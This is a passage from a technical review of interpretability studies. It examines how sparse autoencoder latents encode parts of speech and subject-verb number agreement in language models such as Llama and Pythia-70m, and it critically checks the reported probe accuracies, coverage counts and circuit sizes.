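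Salience has a weakness too, similar to the one Torroba Hennigen's group found in rankings of neurons by probe weight. A weight depends on the scale of the latent. A latent with a typical strength of 10 and a weight of 0.2 adds 2 to the probe's score, while one with a strength of 1 and a weight of 1 adds only 1 but ranks higher. Unless all latents are on the same scale, the top-ranked ones may not contribute most.

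### Predicting tags from 498 latents

The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, about 0.4% of the dictionary, and 12% of these latents belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues trained a single classifier to choose among all 17 tags using only these latents. In cross-validation, it had an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro-F1 of 0.76. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all tags, so a rare tag such as "symbol" counts as much as a common one such as "noun".

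They also replaced some or all of the 498 with latents picked at random:

| Share of the 498 kept | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The selected latents carry much more information about parts of speech than random ones. Random latents are a weak baseline, though, because most latents in such a large dictionary are active on very few tokens. A stricter comparison would use random latents that are active about as often as the selected ones. When the team lowered the coverage threshold until the selected set was a third of its original size, performance fell by only about five points, so the full set contains some redundancy.

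The paper reports higher scores, 0.89 and 0.81, for a separate training and test split. The tag-by-tag breakdown for these scores covers 177,410 tokens, which is 70% of the treebank and much more than one would expect in a test set. The scores seem to come from the training text, so the cross-validated figures are safer to rely on.

The choice of layer 30 could matter, since activations near the output have a lot to do with the next word. Sun and colleagues found that many of the frequently active latents in Gemma's last layers raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. A latent that is active on determiners at that depth might represent something closer to "a noun comes next". Bondielli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15. The combined sets were similar in size, with 530 latents at layer 2 (macro-F1 0.77) and 501 at layer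 15 (macro-F1 0.79). For layer 30, this comparison uses the 0.81 from the doubtful split alongside the accuracy from cross-validation, so the apparent rise with depth may not be real. The number of latents the method selects is stable across layers, but it makes no sense to ask whether they are the same latents, because each layer has its own dictionary.

### Overlap between the groups

A group that covers nouns may also be active on verbs. To check, the team used the held-out part of GUM to compute $M_{c,c'}$ for every pair of tags, which is the share of tokens with tag *c* on which the group for tag *c′* has at least one active latent. When the two tags are the same, $M_{c,c'}$ is the group's coverage on new text, and it was about 0.95 or higher for most tags. The groups therefore aren't specific to the sentences used to find them, although many of the same words will occur in both parts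 of the treebank.

To summarise the overlap, they defined a distinctiveness score:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}} .$$

The paper describes a score of 1 as meaning that a tag's latents are active only on that tag's tokens, but the formula measures something slightly different. For each tag, it adds up the activity of all 17 groups on that tag's tokens, so D("noun") is 1 if only the noun group is active on nouns. The noun group could also be active on every verb, but that would lower the score for verbs, not nouns.

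The average D was 0.27. If every group were active on every token, it would be 1/17, or about 0.06, which the paper takes as the chance level. Dividing the typical coverage of 0.95 by 0.27 gives about 3.5, so on an average word the correct group is active together with two or three others. The groups respond to differences between word classes, but knowing which groups are active is often not enough to identify the tag.

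Distinctiveness was 0.15 at layer 2 and 0.32 at layer 15, although Bondielli and colleagues call it stable across layers. With the same coverage, 0.15 would mean that about six groups are active on each word. Latents for "meaningful words" in general would produce this kind of overlap. Sun and colleagues found such latents mainly in early layers, though in a different model.

Some of the overlap comes from words with more than one use. The verb group is often active on nouns that can also be verbs, such as "drink". Subordinating conjunctions share latents with prepositions, and English words like "after" and "since" can be either. In these cases the latents seem to respond to the word itself at least as much as to its role in the sentence.

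### Short controlled sentences

Natural text mixes many influences, so the team also wrote simple sentences around 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". They made versions with an extra adjective or adverb, and then with punctuation as well. If at least one latent in a group was active on a word, they counted that as predicting the group's tag for the word. Average recall was 0.94, ranging from 0.80 to 0.85 in the "There is" sentences and about 0.97 in the others. Average precision was only 0.19. Since each word has one correct tag, these averages mean that about five groups were active on each word.

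Part of the reason is that some latents are active on whatever comes first. When the team put "1." in front of one sentence that began with "I", the latents that had been active on "I" became active on "1" instead, so they had been responding to the word's position rather than its part of speech. Sun and colleagues found something similar in Gemma, where some frequently active latents track the distance from the start of the input. This is especially misleading here because nine of the twelve templates begin with "I".

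The precision figures show roughly how much this matters. In sentences like "I walk", recall was 0.975 and precision 0.162, which implies 12 active groups over the two words. Adding an adverb raises the total to about 16.6, and adding punctuation raises it to about 20.4. Later words cannot affect the activations of earlier ones, so the adverb activates between four and five groups and the punctuation about four. The first word inflates the count, but the groups still overlap on later words.

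Based on the controlled sentences, Bondielli and colleagues also describe the activations as largely additive. When they add "loyal" to "There is a dog", more adjective latents become active, and the latents for the other words mostly stay as they were. However, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when up to five adjectives were added in front of a noun, some of the latents that had been active without them dropped out. The share of lost latents rose with the number of adjectives, typically by roughly 20 percent over the five steps. The two findings are compatible because a group counts as active if any one of its latents is, so it can look stable while the active latents in it change.

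### Control tasks and the role of word identity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-tag control, under the name "control task", to measure how easily a probe can memorise words. The random tags have the same overall frequencies as the real ones, and each word keeps its random tag in every sentence. A probe can't predict the random tags of words missing from its training data better than chance. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

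Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model built from two LSTM layers, and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word embeddings. The figures are percentages for 45 English tags:

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
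| untrained LSTM | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer is barely more accurate on real tags but is much better at memorising. It also often labelled singular proper nouns that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them. If so, the probe had constructed a category that the model's activations did not contain as a unit. This is a good reason to use linear probes, as Bondielli and colleagues did. Of the two ELMo layers compared, layer 1 gives higher accuracy on real tags, but this may be because word identity is easier to read there.

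High selectivity is not enough to show that activations encode a property, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that they do. The untrained LSTM has learned nothing about how words behave in context, but its selectivity is still 20.6 points, because real tags are easier to learn from word identity than random tags are. Most words that end in "-ly" are adverbs, for example, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings, so a probe can learn one rule that works for many words instead of learning each word separately, as it must with random tags.

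*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe, which contradicted the study's other results. The activations contain word identity, so a score on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe.

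Bondielli and colleagues ran the random-tag control on their latents and compared the latents with two kinds of raw activation:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| latents, random tags | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| latents, real tags | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| embeddings (layer 0) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The paper's text gives the macro-F1 for latents with real tags as 0.97 in one place, but its table gives 0.78, which fits the reported gap of 34 to 37 points between real and random tags. The paper also says the latent probe uses about an eighth as many inputs as the raw ones. That ratio matches the set of 498 latents against 4,096 coordinates, so the second row may describe this small set rather than the whole dictionary.

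Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the gap between scores on real and random tags that lexical identity plays a minor role. The layer-0 result is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because a probe on embeddings does exactly as well as the probe on latents. An embedding is the vector the model looks up for a word piece before any context is added, so a probe on embeddings must give "play" the same tag in "a play" and "they play". Word identity alone is therefore enough to explain the overall score. The random-tag control cannot rule this out, because it tests whether a probe can memorise arbitrary tags, not whether it recognises words.

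The latents may still contain more than word identity. Two probes with the same overall score can make different errors, and the probe on latents might tag "play" correctly from context while losing accuracy elsewhere. The higher score for raw activations suggests that the model has contextual information about word class at layer 30, some of which the probe on latents fails to recover. A better test would score the probes only on words that occur with several tags, or use different words for training and testing, as Stańczak and colleagues did with neurons.

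The random-tag control also cannot show whether a probe relies on position, which matters here because some latents respond to the first word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of model reasoning, adapts the control to this problem by assigning a random label to each position, so a probe can only succeed by using information about where in the sequence an activation comes from. Running the same control on GUM would show how much the probes can rely on a word's position in the sentence.

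### Single latents and their effects

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that parts of speech do not correspond to single latents, because each probe uses many latents and each category needs several to reach 95% coverage. But a probe will use extra latents whenever they improve its score a little, even if one latent is nearly sufficient. The single-latent probe that Gao and colleagues used for other tasks would test this directly.

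Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, ran this test for parts of speech on autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b. They were comparing versions of a design in which the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 512, and so on up to 32,768. This pushes general categories into the earliest latents, so they added parts of speech to their tests, expecting them to appear there. They used the score to compare autoencoders, so the same model could have a good single latent for a word class in one autoencoder and not in another.

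Some latents also group words differently from the 17 tags. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* describes a latent in Pythia-70m that is active mainly on nouns that are objects or belong to prepositional phrases. It resembles a latent for accusative case more than one for nouns, and a study using only part-of-speech tags would record it as an incomplete noun latent.

Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model, one autoencoder and one language, and that their controlled sentences are few and mostly concern nouns and verbs. They point out that probe weights are not causal evidence. They did not change any latents while the model was running, so it is unknown whether Llama uses the 498 latents to process grammar.

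Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, did intervene, though in a much simpler setting. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from a small artificial grammar of English. TopK autoencoders trained on its activations had latents for every part of speech in the grammar, including one that was active only on adjectives, wherever they occurred, which is about as localised as the encoding of a word class can be. They then held the adjective latent at fixed values while the model generated text, ranging from its largest observed activation to the negative of that value. The proportions of nouns, verbs and other classes in the output hardly changed, and neither did the share of grammatical sentences.

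A null result like this is weak evidence by itself, but Menon and colleagues also trained autoencoders with an extra loss term that rewards latents for having predictable effects on the output. These autoencoders had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and holding those latents at fixed values changed the text. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, and a higher value for the adjective latent produced more nouns, although the sentences became less grammatical once the proportions of parts of speech shifted much. The model could therefore respond to a direction related to adjectives, but the ordinary autoencoder's adjective latent did not have that effect, even though it identified adjectives very well.

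## How the number of latents varies between word classes

Parts of speech differ widely in how many latents they need. In the dictionary that Bondielli and colleagues studied, about four latents cover 95% of coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "or", while adjectives need about 81. Closed classes generally need fewer latents than open ones, and Dalvi's and Durrani's groups found a similar pattern with neurons. Closed classes may need fewer because the model encodes them more abstractly, or because they contain so few words that one latent for each common word is enough.

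### Counts for each tag

The paper's appendix gives the size of each tag's coverage group as a percentage of the latents with non-zero weights in that tag's probe. The coverage counts below are that percentage multiplied by the number of those latents, and they agree with the four counts that the paper states directly. The F1 scores come from the classifier on the 498 selected latents and are probably somewhat inflated, because it was tested on its training text.

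| Tag | Class | Latents with non-zero weight | Latents for 95% coverage (arithmetic) | Distinctiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun | open | 10,043 | 34 | 0.336 | 0.90 |
| interjection | open | 1,010 | 38 | 0.093 | 0.52 |
| verb | open | 7,404 | 52 | 0.303 | 0.90 |
| proper noun | open | 5,252 | 60 | 0.273 | 0.83 |
| adverb | open | 5,218 | 72 | 0.217 | 0.81 |
| adjective | open | 8,877 | 81 | 0.305 | 0.85 |
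| coordinating conjunction | closed | 645 | 4 | 0.261 | 0.96 |
| particle | closed | 1,694 | 8 | 0.317 | 0.88 |
| determiner | closed | 2,647 | 11 | 0.350 | 0.94 |
| numeral | closed | 1,001 | 12 | 0.345 | 0.90 |
| adposition | closed | 6,511 | 16 | 0.350 | 0.91 |
| subordinating conjunction | closed | 3,762 | 17 | 0.224 | 0.75 |
| pronoun | closed | 2,623 | 20 | 0.225 | 0.94 |
| auxiliary | closed | 2,651 | 28 | 0.301 | 0.92 |
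| punctuation | other | 2,129 | 7 | 0.333 | 0.96 |
| symbol | other | 460 | 26 | 0.299 | 0.49 |
| X (leftover) | other | 916 | 82 | 0.122 | 0.24 |

Every open class needs more latents for coverage than any closed class. The average is about 56 for open classes and 15 for closed ones. Nouns need the fewest of any open class, at 34, and auxiliaries need the most of any closed class, at 28.

The contrast is weaker for latents with non-zero weights. Adpositions (in English, mostly prepositions) have 6,511 such latents, more than proper nouns or adverbs, although 16 latents are enough to cover this word class. Most adpositions in a text are a few very common words such as "of" and "in", so a few latents can be active on nearly all of them. But many adpositions have other uses, as when "after" introduces a clause or "to" is a particle before a verb. The probe gives a non-zero weight to any latent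 that helps to separate these uses, including latents that count against the tag.

Nouns have the most weighted latents, but covering them takes fewer than half as many latents as covering adjectives. Interjections have fewer weighted latents than most closed classes, possibly because interjections are rare.

Rarity also makes some of the coverage counts unreliable. The classifier's results include only 331 words tagged X, so the group for X has about one latent for every four words. The group's coverage falls to 73% on held-out text, which suggests that many of its latents fit individual words in the training text. The classifier's precision on X is 0.14, so about six in seven of the words it labels X belong to other tags. Its precision on interjections is 0.36.

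Distinctiveness, which is low when many other groups are active on a tag's words, shows no clear difference between open and closed classes. It averages 0.25 for open classes and 0.30 for closed classes, and the open-class average rises to 0.29 without interjections. An average interjection activates about ten groups. Nouns and determiners each activate just under three groups per word, despite having very different vocabularies.

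### One dominant latent or many weak ones

The probes' weights show whether a tag depends mainly on one latent. One latent clearly dominates for determiners and punctuation (largest weight about 5.5 for each), coordinating conjunctions (4.3) and pronouns (2.7). Adjectives, proper nouns and adverbs have flat profiles, with largest weights of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73. Verbs are the exception among the open classes, with one latent at about 2.2.

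In a logistic probe, each one-unit increase in a latent's strength multiplies the odds of the tag by $e^{w}$, where *w* is the latent's weight. This factor is about 245 for the top determiner latent and 2.2 for the top adjective latent. The comparison is rough because latents can differ in their typical strength.

A dominant latent does not have to represent the whole category. The coverage method adds latents in order of weight, so if the dominant determiner latent were active on almost every determiner, the count would be 1. But the top ten determiner latents together cover less than 95% of determiners, and the top 51 verb latents, which include the dominant one, cover less than 95% of verbs. The dominant latents are better described as strong evidence for part of a category, as a latent for "the" would be for determiners. The results don't rule out a more general latent further down the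 ranking.

Some latents also rank among the ten highest for several tags. One ranks this high for auxiliaries, coordinating conjunctions and particles, and another for determiners, pronouns and punctuation. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that such latents may have several functions. Sentence position might explain some of the overlap, since pronouns, determiners and opening quotation marks often start a sentence.

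### Few words or a more abstract category

Bondielli and colleagues favour the explanation based on the number of words. They read the coverage counts mainly as a measure of how much the words in each class vary.

Word counts support this for determiners. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists 17,332 determiners in GUM but only 29 different forms. The counts imply that six dictionary words ("the", "a", "this", "all", "that" and "some") account for at least 87% of the determiners, and probably well over 90%. Those six words have nine forms, including "an", "these" and "those". Nine latents, one per form, would therefore come close to 95% coverage, and the actual group has 11.

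For each word in their short controlled sentences, Bondielli and colleagues measured the share of the tag's latents that were active. This share was constant across sentences where the determiner was always "the", and varied only where some sentences had "a" or "an" and others had a plural noun with no determiner. They conclude that the latents respond to the form of the determiner.

The latents at "the" must be the same in "I see the dog" and "I see the cat", whatever they represent, because the text up to and including "the" is identical. This match is weak evidence that the latents are specific to the word "the", since a general determiner latent would give the same result. The sentences with "have" and "had" are more informative, because the share of active auxiliary latents has one peak for each form. But the two forms also differ in tense, so the latents could be responding to tense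 rather than to the specific word.

Other tags are harder to explain by the number of words alone. The following counts come from different releases of GUM, so small differences between them mean little:

| Tag | Different word forms | Words in the text | Latents for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | 29 | 17,332 | 11 |
| numeral | 713 | 4,274 | 12 |
| adjective | 2,677 | 16,637 | 81 |
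| noun | 6,628 | 31,571 | 34 |

Universal Dependencies treats numerals as a closed class, but the number of possible numerals is unlimited. According to the published frequencies, the twelve most common make up less than 40% of all numerals in GUM. Twelve latents that each responded to a single numeral could not reach 95% coverage, so some latents in the group must respond to many different numerals. The group covers 99.4% of numerals in held-out text, the highest figure for any tag. This coverage could still depend on spelling, because a latent for strings of digits would cover many numerals without representing the grammatical class.

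"Time" is one of the most common nouns in GUM, but it appears as a noun only 300 times in the Universal Dependencies annotation, about 1% of all nouns. Latents for 34 individual nouns would fall far short of 95%, so the noun group must contain much broader latents. The noun group is larger than the determiner group, yet its latents have to be more general on average, so the number of latents is a poor measure of how abstract an encoding is.

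*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes a process that could produce both patterns. Its experiments suggest that the most common tokens each have their own latent, while less common tokens share latents with others of similar meaning. For example, "the" would have its own latent, while less common nouns would share latents for foods or vehicles. The number of latents for a word class would then depend on how many words it contains, how often they occur and how they group by meaning. This might help explain why adjectives need more latents than nouns, but nobody has checked whether adjectives share latents less.

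The counts also change with depth. Bondielli and colleagues give them for four tags at three layers:

| Tag | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| proper noun | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| adposition | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| subordinating conjunction | 7 | 51 | 17 |

They describe this as a modest redistribution, since no tag changes by a factor of ten. But at layer 2 adpositions need about six times as many latents as nouns, the opposite of the pattern at layer 30. The vocabulary is the same at every layer, so the number of words in a class cannot explain the reversal. Very broad latents could explain why nouns need so few at layer 2. Sun and colleagues found that, in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, a combined category of nouns and proper nouns predicted the activity of some frequently active latents well, and verbs predicted it less well. If Llama's dictionary has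 such latents too, a few of them would cover most nouns.

### What the overlaps between tags suggest

Many overlaps could come from latents for individual words. The Universal Dependencies annotation of GUM has "work" as a noun 121 times and as a verb 107 times. Only about a tenth of all words are verbs, so a latent that is active on every occurrence of "work" is good evidence for a verb. It is also good evidence for a noun, so it could enter both groups without containing any information about how "work" is used in a particular sentence.

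The same explanation fits the overlap between subordinating conjunctions and adpositions. A latent for "that" could serve three tags, since the word appears in GUM 1,343 times as a pronoun, 885 times as a subordinating conjunction and 338 times as a determiner. Adverbs overlap with five other tags. Some of that overlap is probably due to words such as "first" and "more", which are often adjectives too, but Bondielli and colleagues suspect that some adverb latents respond to context or position instead.

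The overlap between adjectives and nouns needs a different explanation, because few common adjectives are also common nouns. In Universal Dependencies, "good" appears 368 times as an adjective and 18 times as a noun, and "new" never appears as a noun. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to syntax, since adjectives modify nouns and usually come just before them. At layer 30, the noun group might be active on an adjective because the model is predicting a noun next.

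The controlled sentences also suggest that context affects which latents are active. Some adjective latents are active in "There is a dog", which contains no adjective, and some adverb latents are active in "I walk". These latents might respond to positions where a modifier could occur, or to properties that nouns share with adjectives and verbs share with adverbs. The latents for nouns and proper nouns also overlap, and the two classes appear in many of the same positions.

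Another problem with interjections is the label itself, which annotators apply to words as different as "like", "well" and "God" when they serve a conversational purpose. In GUM, annotators tagged "no" as an interjection 106 times and as a determiner 176 times. If a tag groups words by conversational purpose, a latent that responds to the word or its syntax will match the tag poorly, however clear the latent is.

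### One word in two classes

Words that can be both nouns and verbs also make it possible to separate information about the word from information about its class. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this with activations from six language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They averaged the activations of 78 word forms separately for their noun and verb uses, and split each average into four parts:

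$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

Here, μ is the overall average, α is what word *i* has in common across both uses, β is what all words in class *c* share, and γ is the remainder specific to that word in that class. Suppose "walk" shifts by (2, 1) when it changes from noun to verb, while the average word shifts by (2, 0). The change in β accounts for the shared (2, 0), and the change in γ accounts for the remaining (0, 1).

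Excluding variation between individual contexts, the word component made up 66% to 85% of the representation's squared size, depending on the model. The shared class component made up 4% to 8%, and the part specific to a word in a class made up 10% to 25%. This last part was almost absent in the embeddings and grew through the layers.

The models therefore have a direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, but each word's representation also changes in its own way between noun and verb uses. To test whether these word-specific changes carry information about class, Houghton and colleagues removed the shared direction and trained a separate probe for each word. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the probes still told noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

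This would help explain why verbs have one dominant latent but need 52 for coverage. The dominant latent could reflect the shared direction, and the others could reflect differences that only some verbs show. The explanation is tentative because Houghton and colleagues did not study Llama or use an autoencoder. Their method also cannot distinguish a change unique to one word from one shared by a small set, such as verbs of motion.

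The same method, applied to 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, gave a shared class component of 5% to 10% and a component specific to a word in a role of 5% to 9%. Syntactic role seems to depend less on the individual word than part of speech does.

### Testing held-out and invented words

New words would separate the two explanations more directly than any count, since a latent for one known word should not respond to them.

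Several studies have run such tests without autoencoders. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) trained a part-of-speech probe on activations from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and tested it on words missing from the probe's training data. Its accuracy settled at around 90%, though DeBERTa had seen those words during its own training.

Kim and Smolensky (2021) gave BERT invented words, added as new tokens, in sentences that made their category clear, then tested whether it could use them correctly in other sentences. BERT could infer whether a word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. But *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) points out that this took up to 50 rounds of fine-tuning at a high learning rate, so the result shows what BERT can learn with considerable help.

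*Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) adapted the experiment and tracked the new tokens' embeddings during training. Words used as nouns moved towards the region of known nouns, wherever they had started. The study then made embeddings for new words from a two-dimensional map of these regions, with no further training. BERT scored 0.93 on distinguishing adjectives from adverbs and 0.81 on distinguishing nouns from verbs. A few dimensions can therefore encode much of these distinctions, at least in BERT's embeddings.

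Current models can also classify invented words when asked. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two other models correctly sorted every invented verb in a set of sentences into verbs of transfer and verbs of motion. They also recognised between 95% and 100% of invented adjectives of the "asleep" type, which cannot normally come before a noun. These answers don't show how the models' activations encode the classes.

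*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) replaced words in a Universal Dependencies treebank with plausible invented words of the same detailed part of speech, producing sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Someone could do the same with GUM and check whether the noun group is still active on invented nouns and the other groups are inactive. Llama would split many invented words into several tokens, so the test should include the last token as well as the first.

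This wouldn't work well for determiners, since it is difficult to invent a new one that sounds natural. Instead, researchers could select the determiner latents without using any examples of "every" or "another", then test whether the group is active on those words. If the group contains only latents for other specific determiners, it should be inactive on most occurrences of these two words.

A simpler check measures how much of a latent's activation falls on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applied it to latents that other methods had linked to reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 30% and 78% of these latents had more than half of their total activation on 30 tokens. The same measure could show whether noun latents depend on particular words. It would be much less useful for determiners, because GUM has only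 29 determiner forms, so even a perfectly general determiner latent would have nearly all its activation on about 30 tokens.

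## Interventions on number agreement in English

Subject-verb agreement suits causal tests better than word classes do, because one input word determines which of two verb forms is correct. For example, the next verb should be singular ("is", "runs") after "The man that the dog sees" and plural ("are", "run") after "The men that the dog sees". The prompts differ only in the subject, which changes in little except number. The model predicts the verb at "sees", which is the same word in both prompts, so attention has to carry information about the subject there, past the singular noun "dog". Patching a latent between the two prompts tests whether the latent affects the choice of verb.

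### Circuits made of latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024; conference version 2025) used such pairs to find the latents that agreement depends on in Pythia-70m. They trained one autoencoder on the model's embeddings and separate ones on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of the six layers. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents.

They write each activation as its reconstruction plus an error term, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output stays the same, but an experimenter can now change one latent and leave the rest alone. The effect of doing so is the latent's indirect effect:

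$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x \mid a \leftarrow a'\big) - m(x).$$

Here *x* is a prompt such as "The teacher", *m* is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", *a* is the latent's strength in this prompt, and *a′* is its strength in "The teachers". An exact calculation takes a separate run of the model for every latent at every token. Marks and colleagues instead estimated the effect from the slope of *m*:

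$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

Suppose a plural latent has a strength of 0 at "teacher" and 3 at "teachers", and *m* at first rises by 0.5 for each unit. The estimated effect is then 1.5. If the slope falls steadily to 0.1 by the time the latent reaches 3, the true effect is only 0.9. To reduce such errors, the team averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. This made the estimates considerably more accurate in the early layers, where the simple version had the largest errors. A circuit consists of the latents and error terms whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, plus the connections between them.

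The study covers four sentence structures:

| Structure | Example prompt | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| simple | The parents | parents |
| within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers |
| across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete |
| across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries |

In the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, some latents at the subject respond to its number. Others at the next word respond to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and others at the last word before the verb promote singular or plural verb forms. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its latents with this one, so most of them are not specific to one kind of sentence. The overlap is smaller with the circuits for the other two structures, where the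 subject comes immediately before the verb.

Marks and colleagues measured how few latents suffice for number agreement by replacing every node outside a circuit with its average value. A node is one latent or error term at one token position. They scored each circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the model still separates singular from plural as well as usual and 0 if it does no better than with every node averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Circuits built from neurons by the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

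The count for this seemingly compact group is incomplete. The team measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because nodes in earlier layers often respond to specific words and would not carry over to new sentences. The score therefore excludes the earliest steps in reading a noun's number. Results also differ between structures, and the relative-clause circuit that the team examined by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

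The error terms are a bigger problem. Each counts as a single node but is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream, the model performed much worse. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that removing them from Gemma-2 2B, a model about thirty times larger, completely destroys its performance on agreement across a relative clause. Some of the information that agreement depends on must therefore lie outside the dictionaries.

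The comparison with neurons also depends on the method and the kind of neuron. *RelP* (2025) introduced another way to estimate effects from slopes and tested it on the same latents and task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then found that about 100 neurons inside the MLPs, where single coordinates are more likely to be meaningful, were enough to control the model's behaviour on the agreement benchmark of Marks's team. The number of latents in a circuit also depends on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaced the threshold with a procedure that learns which latents to keep, and found smaller circuits that explained more of the model's behaviour. Agreement therefore seems to depend on a small part of the model, but the size of the circuit is only an upper limit on how many latents are needed.

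### Measuring the preference for singular verbs

The size of the 86-node circuit doesn't show how many latents represent grammatical number, because many of its nodes have other functions, such as detecting the start of a clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov study only grammatical number. They use prompts from Marks's team for three of the structures above and add 200 pairs with longer relative clauses.

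Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on what each attention step and each MLP in Pythia-70m adds to the residual stream. A latent's layer then shows where the model added the information, which is hard to see in the residual stream itself. They also trained autoencoders on the embeddings and on the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The autoencoders explained 80% to 90% of the variance in the activations in nearly all cases, but the figure was about the same for an untrained copy of the model.

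Each latent's label gives its layer (starting from 0), component and number. For example, 0:mlp:134 is in the first layer's MLP, and 4:attn:429 is in the fifth layer's attention output. Labels that begin with "we" and "wu" are for latents in the embedding and unembedding dictionaries, respectively.

The output measure covers 367 pairs of singular and plural verb forms. With only "is" and "are", a latent might seem to affect number when it really affects the choice of tense, since "is" often introduces a form like "is running". The list leaves out verbs such as "upholds", which Pythia splits into "up" and "holds", and words such as "houses" that are often nouns. Apart from two correction factors, the preference for singular verbs is

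$$B = \sum_{v} w(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v_{\text{sg}})}{P(v_{\text{pl}})}, \qquad w(v) = \frac{-1}{\ln\big(P(v_{\text{sg}}) + P(v_{\text{pl}})\big)},$$

where $P(v_{\text{sg}})$ and $P(v_{\text{pl}})$ are the probabilities of a verb's two forms. The weight *w* reduces the influence of unlikely verbs, on which the model is unreliable. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for instance, Pythia gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. This pair has a weight of 0.11, while a pair with a combined probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.43. The correction factors shrink the score when an intervention changes how likely the model is to produce these verbs at all.

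### From thousands of latents to a few

Testing every latent on every prompt would take too long, so Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for latents whose strengths differ between singular and plural prompts. They used Cliff's delta, which compares every plural value with every singular value:

$$\delta = P(b_{\text{pl}} > b_{\text{sg}}) - P(b_{\text{pl}} < b_{\text{sg}}).$$

Suppose a latent has strengths of 5, 4 and 1 on three plural nouns and 2, 0 and 0 on three singular ones. The plural value is higher in eight of the nine plural–singular pairs and lower in one, so δ = (8 − 1)/9, or about 0.78. A latent stayed in the search if δ was above 0.7 or below −0.7. The second filter kept latents for which the slope of *B* suggested a large effect.

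The remaining latents went through a swap. For each pair of prompts, the experimenters gave the latent in the plural prompt its value from the singular one, and vice versa. The strength of the effect towards the singular is

$$\text{strength}_{\text{sg}} = \frac{B_{\text{pl}\to\text{sg}} - B_{\text{pl}}}{B_{\text{sg}} - B_{\text{pl}}},$$

where $B_{\text{pl}\to\text{sg}}$ is the score of the plural prompt after the swap. The strength towards the plural uses the same formula with the two numbers exchanged. Imagine that *B* is 2 after "The man in the park" and −1 after "The men in the park". Giving a plural latent at "men" its value from "man" raises *B* from −1 to 0.5. The whole difference between the prompts is 3, so the strength towards the singular is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The opposite swap at "man" lowers *B* from 2 to 1.4, which gives a strength towards the plural of 0.6/3 = 0.2. Solinsky and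 Pakhomov averaged these values over all pairs and counted a latent as important if either average exceeded 0.2.

They measured connections between latents in the same way, but used the strength of a later latent in place of *B*. When they swapped the values of 0:mlp:134 at the subject between singular and plural relative-clause prompts, the value of 5:attn:966 in the plural prompts moved 75% of the way towards its value in the singular prompts. 5:attn:966 is a latent at the last word that promotes plural verbs.

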